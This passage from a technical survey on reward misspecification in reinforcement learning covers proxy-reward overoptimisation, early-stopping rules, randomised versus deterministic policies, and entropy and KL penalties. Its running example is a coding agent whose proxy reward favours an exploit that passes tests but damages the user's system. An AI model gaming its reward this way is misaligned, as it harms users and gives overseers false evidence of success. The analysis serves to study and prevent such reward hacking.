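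In the stepping-stone triangle, a policy that spends 30% of its time on the stepping stone and 0.2% at the goal has a true average reward of −0.1. From there, steepest ascent on the proxy with 5% conflation goes almost straight up to the long upper edge, where the true average is about 0.4. It then follows the edge to the stepping stone, and the true average falls to −1. The angle between the true and proxy rewards in this drawing is less than 3°.

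Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such declines are in small simulated problems: grid worlds, grids with a cliff, trees, and random problems with up to 512 states. For each problem, they drew two reward functions at random and blended them in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then trained policies with varying amounts of optimisation. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell. Larger angles went with larger declines, with a modest correlation of 0.29. Declines were slightly smaller when the discount factor was lower, and the number of states made no detectable difference. The pattern is common in these simple problems, but the 19.3% isn't an estimate of how often real systems fail, because it depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, and random blends are not a good model of the mistakes that designers make.

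### Stopping early

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Inside the polytope, every step raises all the rewards within that angle, provided θ is below 90°. After the path turns along a face, the proxy return grows more slowly for each unit of distance. Training should stop when

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector),

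where the distance is between occupancy measures and the reward vector is the version used to measure the angle. Beyond that point, at least one reward within the allowed angle would fall. Among the policies on the path, the one at the stopping point has the best guaranteed true return, provided the gains for each unit of distance shrink along the way, as they do under steepest ascent.

The rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but it was often expensive. This table gives the share of true return lost through stopping early, when the researchers varied the amount of optimisation with an entropy bonus:

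| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Other grid worlds | 29% | 21% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Random problems | 10% | 0.1% |

The loss arises because the rule guards against every reward within the angle, and only one of them is the true reward. In the stepping-stone triangle, the rule would stop the path described above at the upper edge, where the true average is about 0.4, far better than −1 but well short of the best policy's 0.97.

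Finding θ is harder. If the designers' estimate is too low, the final policy can be as bad as one trained without the rule. In the running example, θ is about 123° because the error of 11 on the exploit outweighs the agreement on the two repairs. When θ is above 90°, steepest ascent from inside the polytope lowers the true return from the first step, and the rule offers no protection because it relies on θ being below 90°. A designer who estimated θ from samples that contained only B and C would get zero, and the rule would let training run all the way to A. In the comments on the blog post, one of the paper's researchers concedes that two rewards often seem close only on the states and actions that people happen to look at.

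Karwowski and colleagues suggest rechecking the true reward during training, for example by consulting experts, and updating the proxy and θ whenever the rule would stop training. That would suit tasks where accurate judgements are available but expensive. In the running example, it would still work only if someone examined an exploit before the agent came to rely on it.

Limiting the agent's abilities is another way to keep it from extreme behaviour. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. Such an agent would do better to ignore the proxy. The paper also proves that for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy and a limit on capability under which the agent improves on the status quo.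 The theorem does not specify what that limit is.

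## When is a random policy better than every deterministic one?

The theorem that some deterministic policy is optimal assumes that the agent observes the state, that it has no adversary, that expected return is the only objective, and that the reward is known. When one of these assumptions fails, the best policy may have to randomise. The case of an unknown reward is the most relevant to reward misspecification, but this section covers the others first because arguments for randomness as a hedge often rely on them.

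### States that look alike

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) describes an agent in a world with two states that it can't tell apart. Going left in state 1 or right in state 2 gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state. The opposite action in each state gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is.

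An agent that could see the state would earn R at every step. An agent with no memory and only one observation has just two deterministic policies, always left and always right. Each earns R at most once and then loses R at every later step. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin at each step earns zero on average. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are 10 for the agent that sees the state, −8 at best for a deterministic policy without memory, and 0 for the agent that tosses a coin. Increasing R can make these gaps arbitrarily large.

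In this example, randomness is a simple substitute for memory, but memory works better. An agent that alternates between left and right makes at most one mistake and then earns R at every step, so its return is at least 8. An agent that remembers its whole history can treat that history as its state, and some deterministic rule is then optimal again.

The best amount of randomness depends on the problem. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996) gives an example in which the best memoryless policy goes east with probability 2 − √2, or about 0.59, whenever the agent sees a hallway. The same probability is optimal in a row of four cells, from west to east: a dead end, a hallway, the goal and a second hallway that ends in a wall. The agent is equally likely to start in either hallway. A deterministic memoryless policy moves in the same direction in both hallways, so it never reaches the goal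 from one of them. The best random policy takes about 2.4 steps on average from either hallway. An agent with memory can go east first and then west if it still sees a hallway, which takes only 1.5 steps on average.

*Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) gives a three-state problem in which the agent observes nothing useful, and the best memoryless policy takes one of two actions about 39% of the time. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in general, so no fast algorithm for it is known.

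### Opponents who can predict

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows that a player always chooses rock will always choose paper. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, use this game to explain why stochastic policies are harder to exploit. They also cite Nash's theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game only if the players may randomise.

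When the stakes are unequal, the best probabilities change. Suppose a security drone can guard one of two gates each night, and an intruder who knows its policy chooses which gate to enter. A break-in causes a loss of 3 at the main gate and 1 at the side gate. The best deterministic policy always guards the main gate and loses 1 every night. If the drone instead guards the main gate with probability 3/4, the expected loss is 0.75 whichever gate the intruder chooses.

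Randomizing works only if the intruder knows the probabilities but not the outcome of each night's draw. An intruder who can see the drone before choosing a gate will always pick the unguarded one, so the drone should go back to guarding the main gate every night.

### Limits on average cost

Suppose a fast trip earns a drone a reward of 10 and uses 4 units of energy, while a slow trip earns 4 and uses 1 unit. The drone's designers limit its expected energy use to 2 units per trip. Always flying fast breaks the limit, and always flying slowly earns 4. Flying fast with probability 1/3 and slowly otherwise uses 2 units and earns 6 on average.

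Larger problems need little randomness. Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning: Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes*, notes that with L limits on expected cost, the best policy randomises in at most L states. This is because the linear programme described earlier has one flow constraint per state and one more for each limit, and a corner solution has at most as many non-zero entries as there are constraints. If the agent visits every state, each state needs at least one non-zero entry, for the action the agent takes there. That leaves at most L entries for second or third actions. A problem with a thousand states and one limit may therefore need a random choice in only one state.

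The designers can also pick a whole policy at random at the start of a run instead of picking each action at random. As noted earlier, such a mixture needs at most one more policy than there are limits, and *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves the same for an agent that acts in continuous time.

When the reward is misspecified, a limit of this kind can be more dangerous than a stricter rule. Suppose the designers of the coding agent can detect damage to the user's system and allow it in at most 2% of tasks. Always choosing the sound repair B satisfies the limit, but the policy that maximises the proxy under the limit takes the exploit A in exactly 2% of tasks. This is the mixture from the first section, which gains 0.002 in proxy return and loses about 0.22 in true return. The designers would do better to forbid the damage, because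 "always B" would then be optimal for the proxy too.

### Averages over the best or worst outcomes

Some designers care about more than the average outcome. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome in one tail of the distribution, such as the worst 5% or the best half.

Suppose a safe action always earns 2, while a gamble earns 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If policies are judged by the average of their best half of outcomes, always taking the safe action and always gambling both score 2. Gambling two-thirds of the time scores about 2.67, because the best half then consists of all the fours and twos, so this random policy is better than both deterministic ones. If policies are judged by their worst half instead, the best policy always takes the safe action. It scores 2, compared with 0 for always gambling and 0.5 for an even mixture.

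Xia, Yu and Glynn (2023), in *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes*, prove that maximising the average over the best outcomes can require a random choice, but only between two actions. Their proof uses a standard formula for CVaR at level α, which covers the best 1 − α of outcomes:

CVaR = min over y of { y + E[max(X − y, 0)] / (1 − α) },

where X is the reward. For a fixed y, the expression in braces is linear in the policy's occupancy measure. The minimum of many linear functions is shaped like an arch, which can be highest in the interior of the polytope. The average over the worst outcomes is instead a maximum of linear functions, and it is shaped like a bowl, so its highest point is at a corner. Xia and colleagues note that deterministic policies remain optimal in many risk-averse problems. CVaR therefore gives a gambler a reason to randomise, but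 usually not a designer who is worried about disasters.

### When the reward is unknown

Suppose the designers think either of two rewards could be the true one. Action X earns 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second, and action Y earns the reverse. Always taking the same action risks a regret of 1. Taking each action half the time has an expected return of 0.5 and a regret of 0.5 under both rewards. No policy has a smaller worst-case regret, because moving probability towards one action increases the regret under the reward that favours the other.

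The symmetry of the example makes the case for randomness look stronger than it usually is. The economist Charles Manski gives the general rule for two actions in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022). Let M_X be the most by which X beats Y under any reward that the designers consider possible, and let M_Y be the most by which Y beats X. If both numbers are positive, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret takes X with probability

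M_X / (M_X + M_Y),

and its worst-case regret is M_X M_Y / (M_X + M_Y). The better fixed action has a worst-case regret equal to the smaller of M_X and M_Y. Randomness always reduces the worst-case regret, and halves it when the stakes are equal, but the benefit shrinks as the stakes become more uneven.

In the bug-fixing example, suppose the designers are unsure whether the proxy is right about A or A is a harmful exploit. If the proxy is right, taking B loses 0.1. If A is an exploit, taking A loses 10.9. The minimax-regret policy, which has the smallest worst-case regret, takes A with probability 0.1/11, or about 0.9%, and otherwise takes B. Its worst-case regret is 0.0991, compared with 0.1 for always taking B. It takes a possibly disastrous action about once in 110 tasks to reduce worst-case regret by less than 0.001.

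The weak repair C gets no probability because B is better under both rewards. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) explains that the same reasoning holds in larger problems. A minimax-regret policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, and it only needs to include those that are optimal under at least one possible reward.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, compute minimax regret for multi-step tasks. A policy's regret under reward r is the best possible return under r minus the policy's own return. The minimax-regret policy minimizes the largest regret over a set of possible rewards. The paper describes this as a game in which the designers choose a policy and an adversary then chooses the reward. For each reward, the regret is linear in the occupancy measure, so the maximum over all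 the rewards is convex and piecewise linear. Its minimum can lie in the interior of the polytope of occupancy measures, where the policy is stochastic.

Their algorithm starts with a short list of rival policies and rewards, and finds the policy with the least regret against that list. It then searches the whole set of rewards for the one under which this policy does worst. It adds that reward and its best policy to the list, and repeats until the search finds nothing worse.

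If the minimax regret is 0.5, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than 0.5 under any reward in the set. The more traditional maximin criterion chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return, which Regan and Boutilier think is too conservative. Suppose X earns 0 and Y earns 0.1 under one reward, while X earns 10 and Y earns 1 under another. The maximin policy always takes Y, giving up 9 under the second reward to gain 0.1 under the first. The minimax-regret policy takes X about 99% of the time.

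If the designers can ask questions about the reward, doing so may be better than randomising. Regan and Boutilier tested yes-or-no questions such as "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?" on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. They asked about the rewards that most affected the current policy or its strongest alternative. The minimax regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, although about two-thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between servers, the regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs.

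When the minimax regret is zero, some policy is optimal under every reward that is still possible. If that policy is a mixture, every deterministic policy in it is also optimal under all those rewards, so the agent has no reason to randomise. The method assumes that people can answer questions about immediate reward. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that people may confuse immediate reward with long-term value, but they do not solve this problem. Marklund and colleagues study the same confusion.

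As in the drone example, it matters what the adversary knows. An adversary who chose between the two rewards after seeing whether the agent took X or Y could always cause a regret of 1. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, say that hedging generally requires a stochastic policy. But they also study a game where the adversary responds to each action, and there a deterministic policy is enough.

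### Guaranteed improvement over a baseline

Designers who already have a working policy may want a guarantee that its replacement will be better. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, look for the policy with the largest improvement over a baseline that holds in every possible version of the environment. The table gives the returns in their example:

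| Policy | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 |
| First alternative | 3 | 1 |
| Second alternative | 2 | 2 |
| Even mixture of the alternatives | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Each alternative matches the baseline in one version and beats it by 1 in the other. The designers do not know which version is real, so neither alternative guarantees any improvement. The even mixture guarantees an expected improvement of 1/2. Petrik and colleagues use the example to prove that no constant factor bounds the loss from considering only deterministic policies. The factor is unbounded because it divides the mixture's guarantee of 1/2 by the deterministic guarantee of zero, but the loss in this example is only 1/2.

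In this example, the transition probabilities are uncertain and the reward is known. Petrik and colleagues say the extension to estimated rewards is straightforward. The improvements of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the same as the payoffs of X and Y.

Randomness is attractive here because both alternatives are at least as good as the baseline in both versions, so neither draw can do harm. In the bug-fixing example, by contrast, one of the options in the mixture may be disastrous. An even mixture here also makes the total improvement more predictable if the designers run the agent many times. But the guarantee is an average over the policy's random draws, and the improvement in any single run is either 0 or 1.

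Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the best policy under their criterion is NP-hard. Their practical algorithm assumes that the designers know exactly how the environment responds to the baseline's actions, which reduces the problem to maximising the worst-case return. This is much easier, but because the uncertainty in their model is separate for each pair of state and action, it has a deterministic solution, so the algorithm loses the hedging that motivated the theorem.

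### Why a prior removes the need to randomise

Randomizing has no advantage if the designers can assign a probability to each possible reward. Let r̄(s, a) be the average of the possible rewards, weighted by these probabilities. A policy's expected return, averaged over the possible rewards, equals its expected return under r̄, so a deterministic policy is optimal, just as it is when designers add up several objectives with fixed weights. The same policy also minimizes expected regret, which is a constant minus this expected return. If the reward that favours X has a probability of 60%, always taking X earns 0.6 on average, and an even mixture earns 0.5. At 50%, every policy earns 0.5, so the mixture is no better than either action.

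Suppose the designers of the coding agent assign probability q to A being an exploit. The average reward for A is then 1 − 11q, which is higher than B's 0.9 only if q is below about 0.9%. This threshold is also the minimax-regret probability of taking A. In the game against the adversary, a prior of 0.9% is the adversary's best mixture because it makes the agent indifferent between A and B. The minimax-regret policy is one of many policies tied at that prior.

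A Bayesian designer who thinks there is at least a 1% chance that A is an exploit should therefore always choose B. If the designer puts that chance at 0.5%, they should always choose A, which has an average return of 0.945. But if A is an exploit, the agent loses 10.9 on every task, whereas the minimax-regret policy would lose about 0.1. Near the switching point, a small error in the prior can lead to a large loss.

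The minimax criterion needs no prior, but the designers must still choose which rewards to include in the set, and an absurd reward counts as much as a plausible one. Suppose A and B are the only actions, and the designers add a far-fetched reward under which A earns 1 and B earns −10. M_A rises from 0.1 to 11, and the minimax-regret policy now takes the suspected exploit about half the time. A Bayesian who gave the new reward a probability of one in a million would barely change their estimate of either action's value.

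The disagreement is therefore about how to handle uncertainty in the reward. Randomness is justified as a hedge only if the agent is judged by its worst case, faces an opponent, or can try again.

### Trying again

Eysenbach and Levine analyse the last possibility. In their example, a cookie is in one of two jars, and the agent keeps looking until it finds the cookie. An agent that always looks in the left jar will search forever if the cookie is in the right one.

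If the agent picks the correct jar with probability π on each attempt, it needs 1/π attempts on average. Suppose the cookie is in jar i with probability pᵢ, and the agent looks there with probability πᵢ. The expected number of attempts is the sum of pᵢ/πᵢ, and Eysenbach and Levine show that this is smallest when πᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. If the cookie is in the left jar with probability 80%, the agent should look left two-thirds of the time. It then needs 1.8 attempts on average, compared with 2 if it looks left half the time or 80% of the time.

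They suggest that this resembles many real tasks, such as a doctor trying different medicines until a patient recovers, or a robot working out what its user wants. Training with an entropy bonus also produces the square-root policy if the reward is chosen suitably, which they think partly explains why such training works. They also show that training with an entropy bonus is equivalent to a game against an adversary who alters the reward (explained in a later section).

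The argument depends on the agent forgetting its failed attempts. An agent that remembers them can look left first and then, if necessary, right, which takes only 1.2 attempts on average. A doctor who remembers which medicine failed would not prescribe it again at random. The argument also assumes that the agent can recognise success and that failure uses up only one attempt. In the bug-fixing example, both the exploit and the sound repair pass the tests, and the first mistake may break the user's system.

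### The case for predictable policies

McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, argues that stochastic policies can be undesirable even when optimal under a constraint. McMahan's example is a self-driving car that changes lanes at random or runs out of fuel. People can more easily predict and trust a deterministic policy, and other agents can coordinate with it.

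Randomness in the policy causes the lane changes, but the car runs out of fuel because the limit applies only to average consumption. A deterministic policy could also exceed that limit on an unlucky day. McMahan therefore also considers "almost sure" limits, which must hold on every possible run, and "anytime" limits, which must hold at every moment of every run. In the earlier drone example, the random policy used 4 units of energy on a third of its trips. If the limit of 2 units applied to every trip, the drone would have to fly slowly and earn 4 instead of 6.

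An agent with memory can get part of the gain from randomness without making random choices. For example, a drone that flies fast on every third trip uses 2 units and earns 6 on average, and people can predict which trips will be fast.

When constraints limit expected cost, linear programming finds the best stochastic policy efficiently, but finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard. It is hard for much the same reason as packing a knapsack with whole items. A stochastic policy can take a high-cost action just often enough to reach the limit, while a deterministic policy must either take it or not. With two such limits, even finding a deterministic policy that satisfies both is NP-hard.

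McMahan's algorithm finds near-optimal policies in time that grows polynomially with the problem size and the required accuracy. It minimises cost while requiring a certain return, rather than maximising return under a cost limit. It adds the return the agent still has to earn to the agent's state, then rounds these values to limit how many it must check. The method works for limits on expected cost, almost-sure limits and anytime limits. It does not work for limits on the probability of exceeding a budget, because problems with those limits are provably hard even to approximate.

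Designers can also prepare several deterministic policies if they will learn the true reward before the agent acts. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, 2026) choose a small set of policies in advance, then pick the best one once they know the real environment. In the example with X and Y, two deterministic policies reduce the regret from 0.5 to zero. Across their test problems, adding a second policy reduced regret the most, and deterministic policies often reached zero regret. Finding the best set is NP-hard even when it contains only one policy. Lutz and colleagues acknowledge that randomised policies might do better on other problems. Their approach suits a rescue team that can survey a disaster area before it sets out, but does not help when the designers learn about a flaw in the reward only from the agent's behaviour.

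## What do entropy and KL penalties change?

For a single decision, the expected return is linear in the action probabilities. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty adds a curved term that falls faster as the policy approaches certainty, so the best policy remains stochastic. How stochastic it is depends on the size of the reward differences relative to the temperature τ.

### The entropy bonus

For one decision, the objective with an entropy bonus is

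J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) + τ H(π),

where τ sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. Suppose we move a little probability from action b to action a. For each unit moved, the objective changes by

r(a) − r(b) − τ(ln π(a) − ln π(b)).

The first part is the gain in reward, and the second is the change in the bonus. At the optimum no such move can help in either direction, so the expression must be zero for every pair of actions. Then r(a) − τ ln π(a) has the same value for every action, and because the probabilities sum to 1,

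π(a) = exp(r(a)/τ) / Σ exp(r(b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all actions b. This is the softmax policy, also known as the Boltzmann policy. The highest value of the objective is τ ln Σ exp(r(b)/τ). With n actions, this "soft maximum" lies between the largest reward and the largest reward plus τ ln n.

In the bug-fixing example, the proxy rewards of A, B and C are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2. At τ = 1 their exponentials are 2.72, 2.46 and 1.22, which gives A about 42% of the probability, B 38% and C 19%. At τ = 0.1 the shares are about 73%, 27% and 0.02%.

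The best policy is never deterministic when τ is above zero, because adding a small enough amount of randomness to a deterministic policy always gains more from the entropy bonus than it loses in reward. For example, if a policy always chooses A, moving 0.01% of its probability to C at τ = 0.1 loses 0.00008 in reward and gains about 0.0001 from the bonus. A larger reward gap or a lower temperature reduces how much probability can be moved for a net gain, but never to zero. The effect is stronger with continuous actions, where a deterministic policy has an entropy of minus infinity.

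### The KL penalty

With a reference policy π0, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − τ KL(π ‖ π0).

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, solve it by guessing the answer and checking it. The guess is

π*(a) = π0(a) exp(r(a)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(b) exp(r(b)/τ).

Taking logarithms gives ln π* = ln π0 + r/τ − ln Z. Substituting this into KL(π ‖ π*) and rearranging turns the objective into

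J(π) = τ ln Z − τ KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards the uniform policy. If π0 takes each of n actions with probability 1/n, then KL(π ‖ π0) = ln n − H(π), so the two objectives differ only by the constant τ ln n. In the bug-fixing example, the uniform policy takes the exploit a third of the time.

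The cautious reference policy from the first section takes A, B and C with probabilities of 1%, 49% and 50%. At τ = 1 the best policy takes them about 1.5%, 65% and 33% of the time. Most of the change is a shift from the weak repair to the sound one. The table compares the two references at other temperatures, with the shares in the order A, B, C:

| Temperature τ | Uniform reference | Cautious reference |
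|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34%, 34%, 32% | 1.0%, 51%, 48% |
| 1 | 42%, 38%, 19% | 1.5%, 65%, 33% |
| 0.1 | 73%, 27%, 0.02% | 5.3%, 95%, 0.09% |
| 0.01 | 99.995%, 0.005%, almost 0 | 99.8%, 0.2%, almost 0 |

As τ grows, the reward counts for less and the policy approaches the reference. As τ shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches the greedy one, even when the reference is cautious. Under the reference, A is 49 times less likely than B, and the reward multiplies A's relative probability by exp(0.1/τ). That factor reaches 49 at τ = 0.1/ln 49, or about 0.026, and at lower temperatures the exploit is the most likely action. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for this crossing point, and describes setting the temperature as choosing between actions with a higher reward and actions the reference already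 favours. The temperatures in common use often lead to collapse, for reasons explained in a later section.

Letting τ approach zero is not always the same as setting it to zero. Suppose A and B tie, as they did under the pass-or-fail reward in the second section. When τ is zero, any mix of the two is optimal. A KL penalty, however weak, keeps the ratio between two equally rewarded actions the same as in the reference policy, so as τ approaches zero the policy settles on 2% A and 98% B.

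With a KL penalty, the best policy also has the same support as the reference policy π0. It gives an action positive probability exactly when π0 does, however high or low the action's reward, so long as the reward is finite. The best policy is therefore deterministic only if π0 is.

### Tasks with many steps

In a longer task, each state is a single decision with action values in place of rewards, as before, except that the values now include later bonuses. With an entropy bonus at every step, the best achievable values satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

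Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = τ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ).

The ordinary Bellman equation changes only in that a soft maximum replaces the maximum over actions. A KL penalty also weights each exponential in the soft maximum by the reference policy's probability π0(a | s). The best policy in each state is the softmax of Q, with the same weights on the exponentials if there is a KL penalty.

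The soft maximum, like the ordinary one, never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs, a property that *A short variational proof of equivalence* (2017) relies on. With a discount factor γ below 1, each application of the soft Bellman equation therefore multiplies the largest error in the estimates by at most γ, so the equation has exactly one solution and repeated application converges to it.

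Without an entropy bonus, the best policy in the two-state problem from the second section always stays in state 1 and earns 10. With a bonus at τ = 1, the best policy stays in state 1 only 75% of the time and returns from state 2 only 52% of the time. The soft value of state 1 is then 12.9, of which 6.9 is reward and 6.0 is bonus. At τ = 0.1, the best policy leaves state 1 about once in a million visits and returns from state 2 about 98% of the time.

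### Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic

Q-learning estimates each action's value and repeatedly moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Ordinary Q-learning uses the highest action estimate in the next state as that state's value. In *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) use the soft maximum instead, and call the method soft Q-learning. They wanted robots to learn all the good ways to do a task, so that a robot that had learned to move in every direction could later specialise in one.

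When there are only a few possible actions, the soft maximum is a simple sum. For a robot with continuous joint forces, it is an integral, and sampling from the softmax policy is hard, so the method trains a second network to produce approximate samples.

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, train the policy itself alongside the values. One network, the critic, estimates the soft value of the current policy. The other, the actor, is the policy. Training repeats these steps:

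1. The agent acts and stores what happened in a memory of past experience.
2. The critic moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the average of Q(s′, a′) − τ ln π(a′ | s′) over the policy's own actions a′.
3. The actor moves towards the softmax of the critic's estimates, by reducing the KL divergence from it.

Haarnoja, Zhou and their co-workers prove that, with finitely many actions and exact calculations, alternating full versions of the last two steps reaches the best policy in whatever family the designers allow. Real systems approximate both steps, and the chosen family limits which policies they can represent. A single bell curve per joint, a common choice, cannot put high probability on two separate actions and little on those between them. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this restriction by shifting sampled actions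 towards actions with higher value, then adding Gaussian noise with variance proportional to τ. The noise replaces the entropy bonus.

### Counting only the current step

Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic reward the agent for entropy at every step, including later ones, so the agent prefers states in which it can act randomly without losing much reward. Many policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's probabilities directly, give a bonus for the current step's entropy but leave entropy out of the return. Schulman and his co-authors compare a KL penalty to a penalty for "mental effort". In those terms, a method that gives only the current-step bonus counts the effort an action takes now but not the effort it will lead to.

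A task from van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, makes the difference easy to calculate. An agent must reach a goal. Going right gets it there, going left leaves it where it is, and each move costs 1. Nothing is ever gained by going left. The table gives the best policy at τ = 1 without discounting, or, for a current-step bonus, the policy at which training settles:

| What the objective includes | Chance of going left | Average number of moves |
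|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0% | 1 |
| Entropy bonus for the current step | 22% | 1.28 |
| KL penalty at every step, uniform reference | 18% | 1.23 |
| Entropy bonus at every step | 37% | 1.58 |

The last two rows differ even though the reference is uniform, because the constant τ ln n, which made no difference when there was only one decision, now adds a reward of 0.69 for every extra move. In a task that never ends, every policy receives the same extra reward, so the constant drops out again. But if moves carried no penalty here, the agent with the entropy bonus could always do better by taking longer to arrive.

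Schulman and his co-authors saw the same effect in Atari games. Their soft version of a standard Q-learning agent did slightly better than the original with an entropy bonus and worse with a KL penalty towards the uniform policy. They suspect that the gain came from the constant by which the two differ, which encourages longer games, but they ran each version only twice per game. Their policy-gradient agent did as well or slightly better when it also counted future entropy.

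Later evidence is less favourable to the cumulative entropy bonus. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, removed the entropy term from soft actor-critic's value estimates but kept it in the actor's update, and performance and robustness were as good or better. They also found that the full bonus could make agents too optimistic or too pessimistic in episodic tasks. Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025), in *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, made the same change to a discrete-action version of soft actor-critic and reported substantial gains across 20 Atari games.

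Designers usually add entropy to help training and seldom value it in itself. But an agent will plan to collect a cumulative entropy bonus as it does any other reward. If the reward is already misspecified, the bonus can add another gap between the proxy and what the designers want.

### Why the policy moves smoothly

Raising A's proxy reward from 0.8999 to 0.9001 switches the greedy policy from B to A but barely changes the softmax policy. At τ = 0.1 with a uniform reference, the softmax policy's probability of choosing A rises from 49.95% to 50.00%.

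*The Policy Cliff* contains a proof of the general result for an entropy bonus. If no reward changes by more than d, then in any state the probability of any set of actions changes by at most

d / (2τ(1 − γ)).

In the proof, a change of d in the rewards changes the soft action values by at most d/(1 − γ), since errors accumulate over later steps. The softmax then turns this change into a change in action probabilities, and it is more sensitive at lower temperatures. The same argument works for a KL penalty, because the reference probabilities do not change with the reward.

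The bound loosens quickly in long tasks at low temperatures. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.1, the bound allows a change of 0.0002 to move up to 10% of the probability. At τ = 0.01 the bound is 100%, so it no longer limits how much probability can move.

Smoothness removes the sudden jump at a tie, but it guarantees little when the reward error is large. The proxy overrates the exploit by 11, not by 0.0002. At τ = 1 with a uniform reference, an agent trained on the true reward would take A about 0.001% of the time, while an agent trained on the proxy takes it 42% of the time. Later sections cover which reward errors regularisation guards against and the true returns of these policies.

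### Training as updating the reference policy

The formula for the KL solution has the same form as Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/τ) as the evidence, and the trained policy as the posterior. It uses β for the temperature, whereas Brekelmans and colleagues use β for 1/τ, so a high β means a strong penalty in the first paper and a weak one in the second.

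In the bug-fixing example at τ = 1, the prior odds of B against C are 49 to 50. The reward multiplies them by exp(0.7), or about 2, so the posterior odds are roughly 2 to 1. The odds of A against B rise only from 1 in 49 to about 1 in 44. A lower temperature makes the reward count as stronger evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as a modest update on the evidence, and a very weak one as treating the evidence as certain. It also cites experiments in which policies trained with an explicit KL penalty got more proxy reward than early-stopped policies at the same KL divergence, but no more true reward.

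On this reading, designers can get the same policy without training. They draw an action from the reference policy, keep it with probability exp((r − 1)/τ), where 1 is the highest reward available, and otherwise draw again. At τ = 1 this keeps every A, 90% of the Bs and 45% of the Cs, and the kept actions have exactly the shares in the table. Korbak and his co-authors mention a simpler filter that discards unacceptable answers outright. If it discarded A, the remaining actions would be about 49.5% B and 50.5% C. No finite penalty could reduce A to zero in this way. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that the equivalence also holds for whole sequences of steps.

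This reading is limited because the "posterior" is not a belief about which reward is true. A designer with such beliefs could choose a single best action, as the previous section explained, whereas the KL solution samples from the updated distribution and treats the proxy's score for the exploit as correct.

The match with Bayes' rule is also exact only when the environment is deterministic. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes the soft objective as an approximation to Bayesian inference when outcomes are random. Exact conditioning on a high reward would also make lucky outcomes more likely, such as calm weather for a drone. The soft objective changes only the probabilities of the agent's actions and keeps those of the weather fixed.

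Korbak and his co-authors concede that their account gives little help in choosing the temperature. It also doesn't explain why, in one set of experiments on language models, reward grew in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

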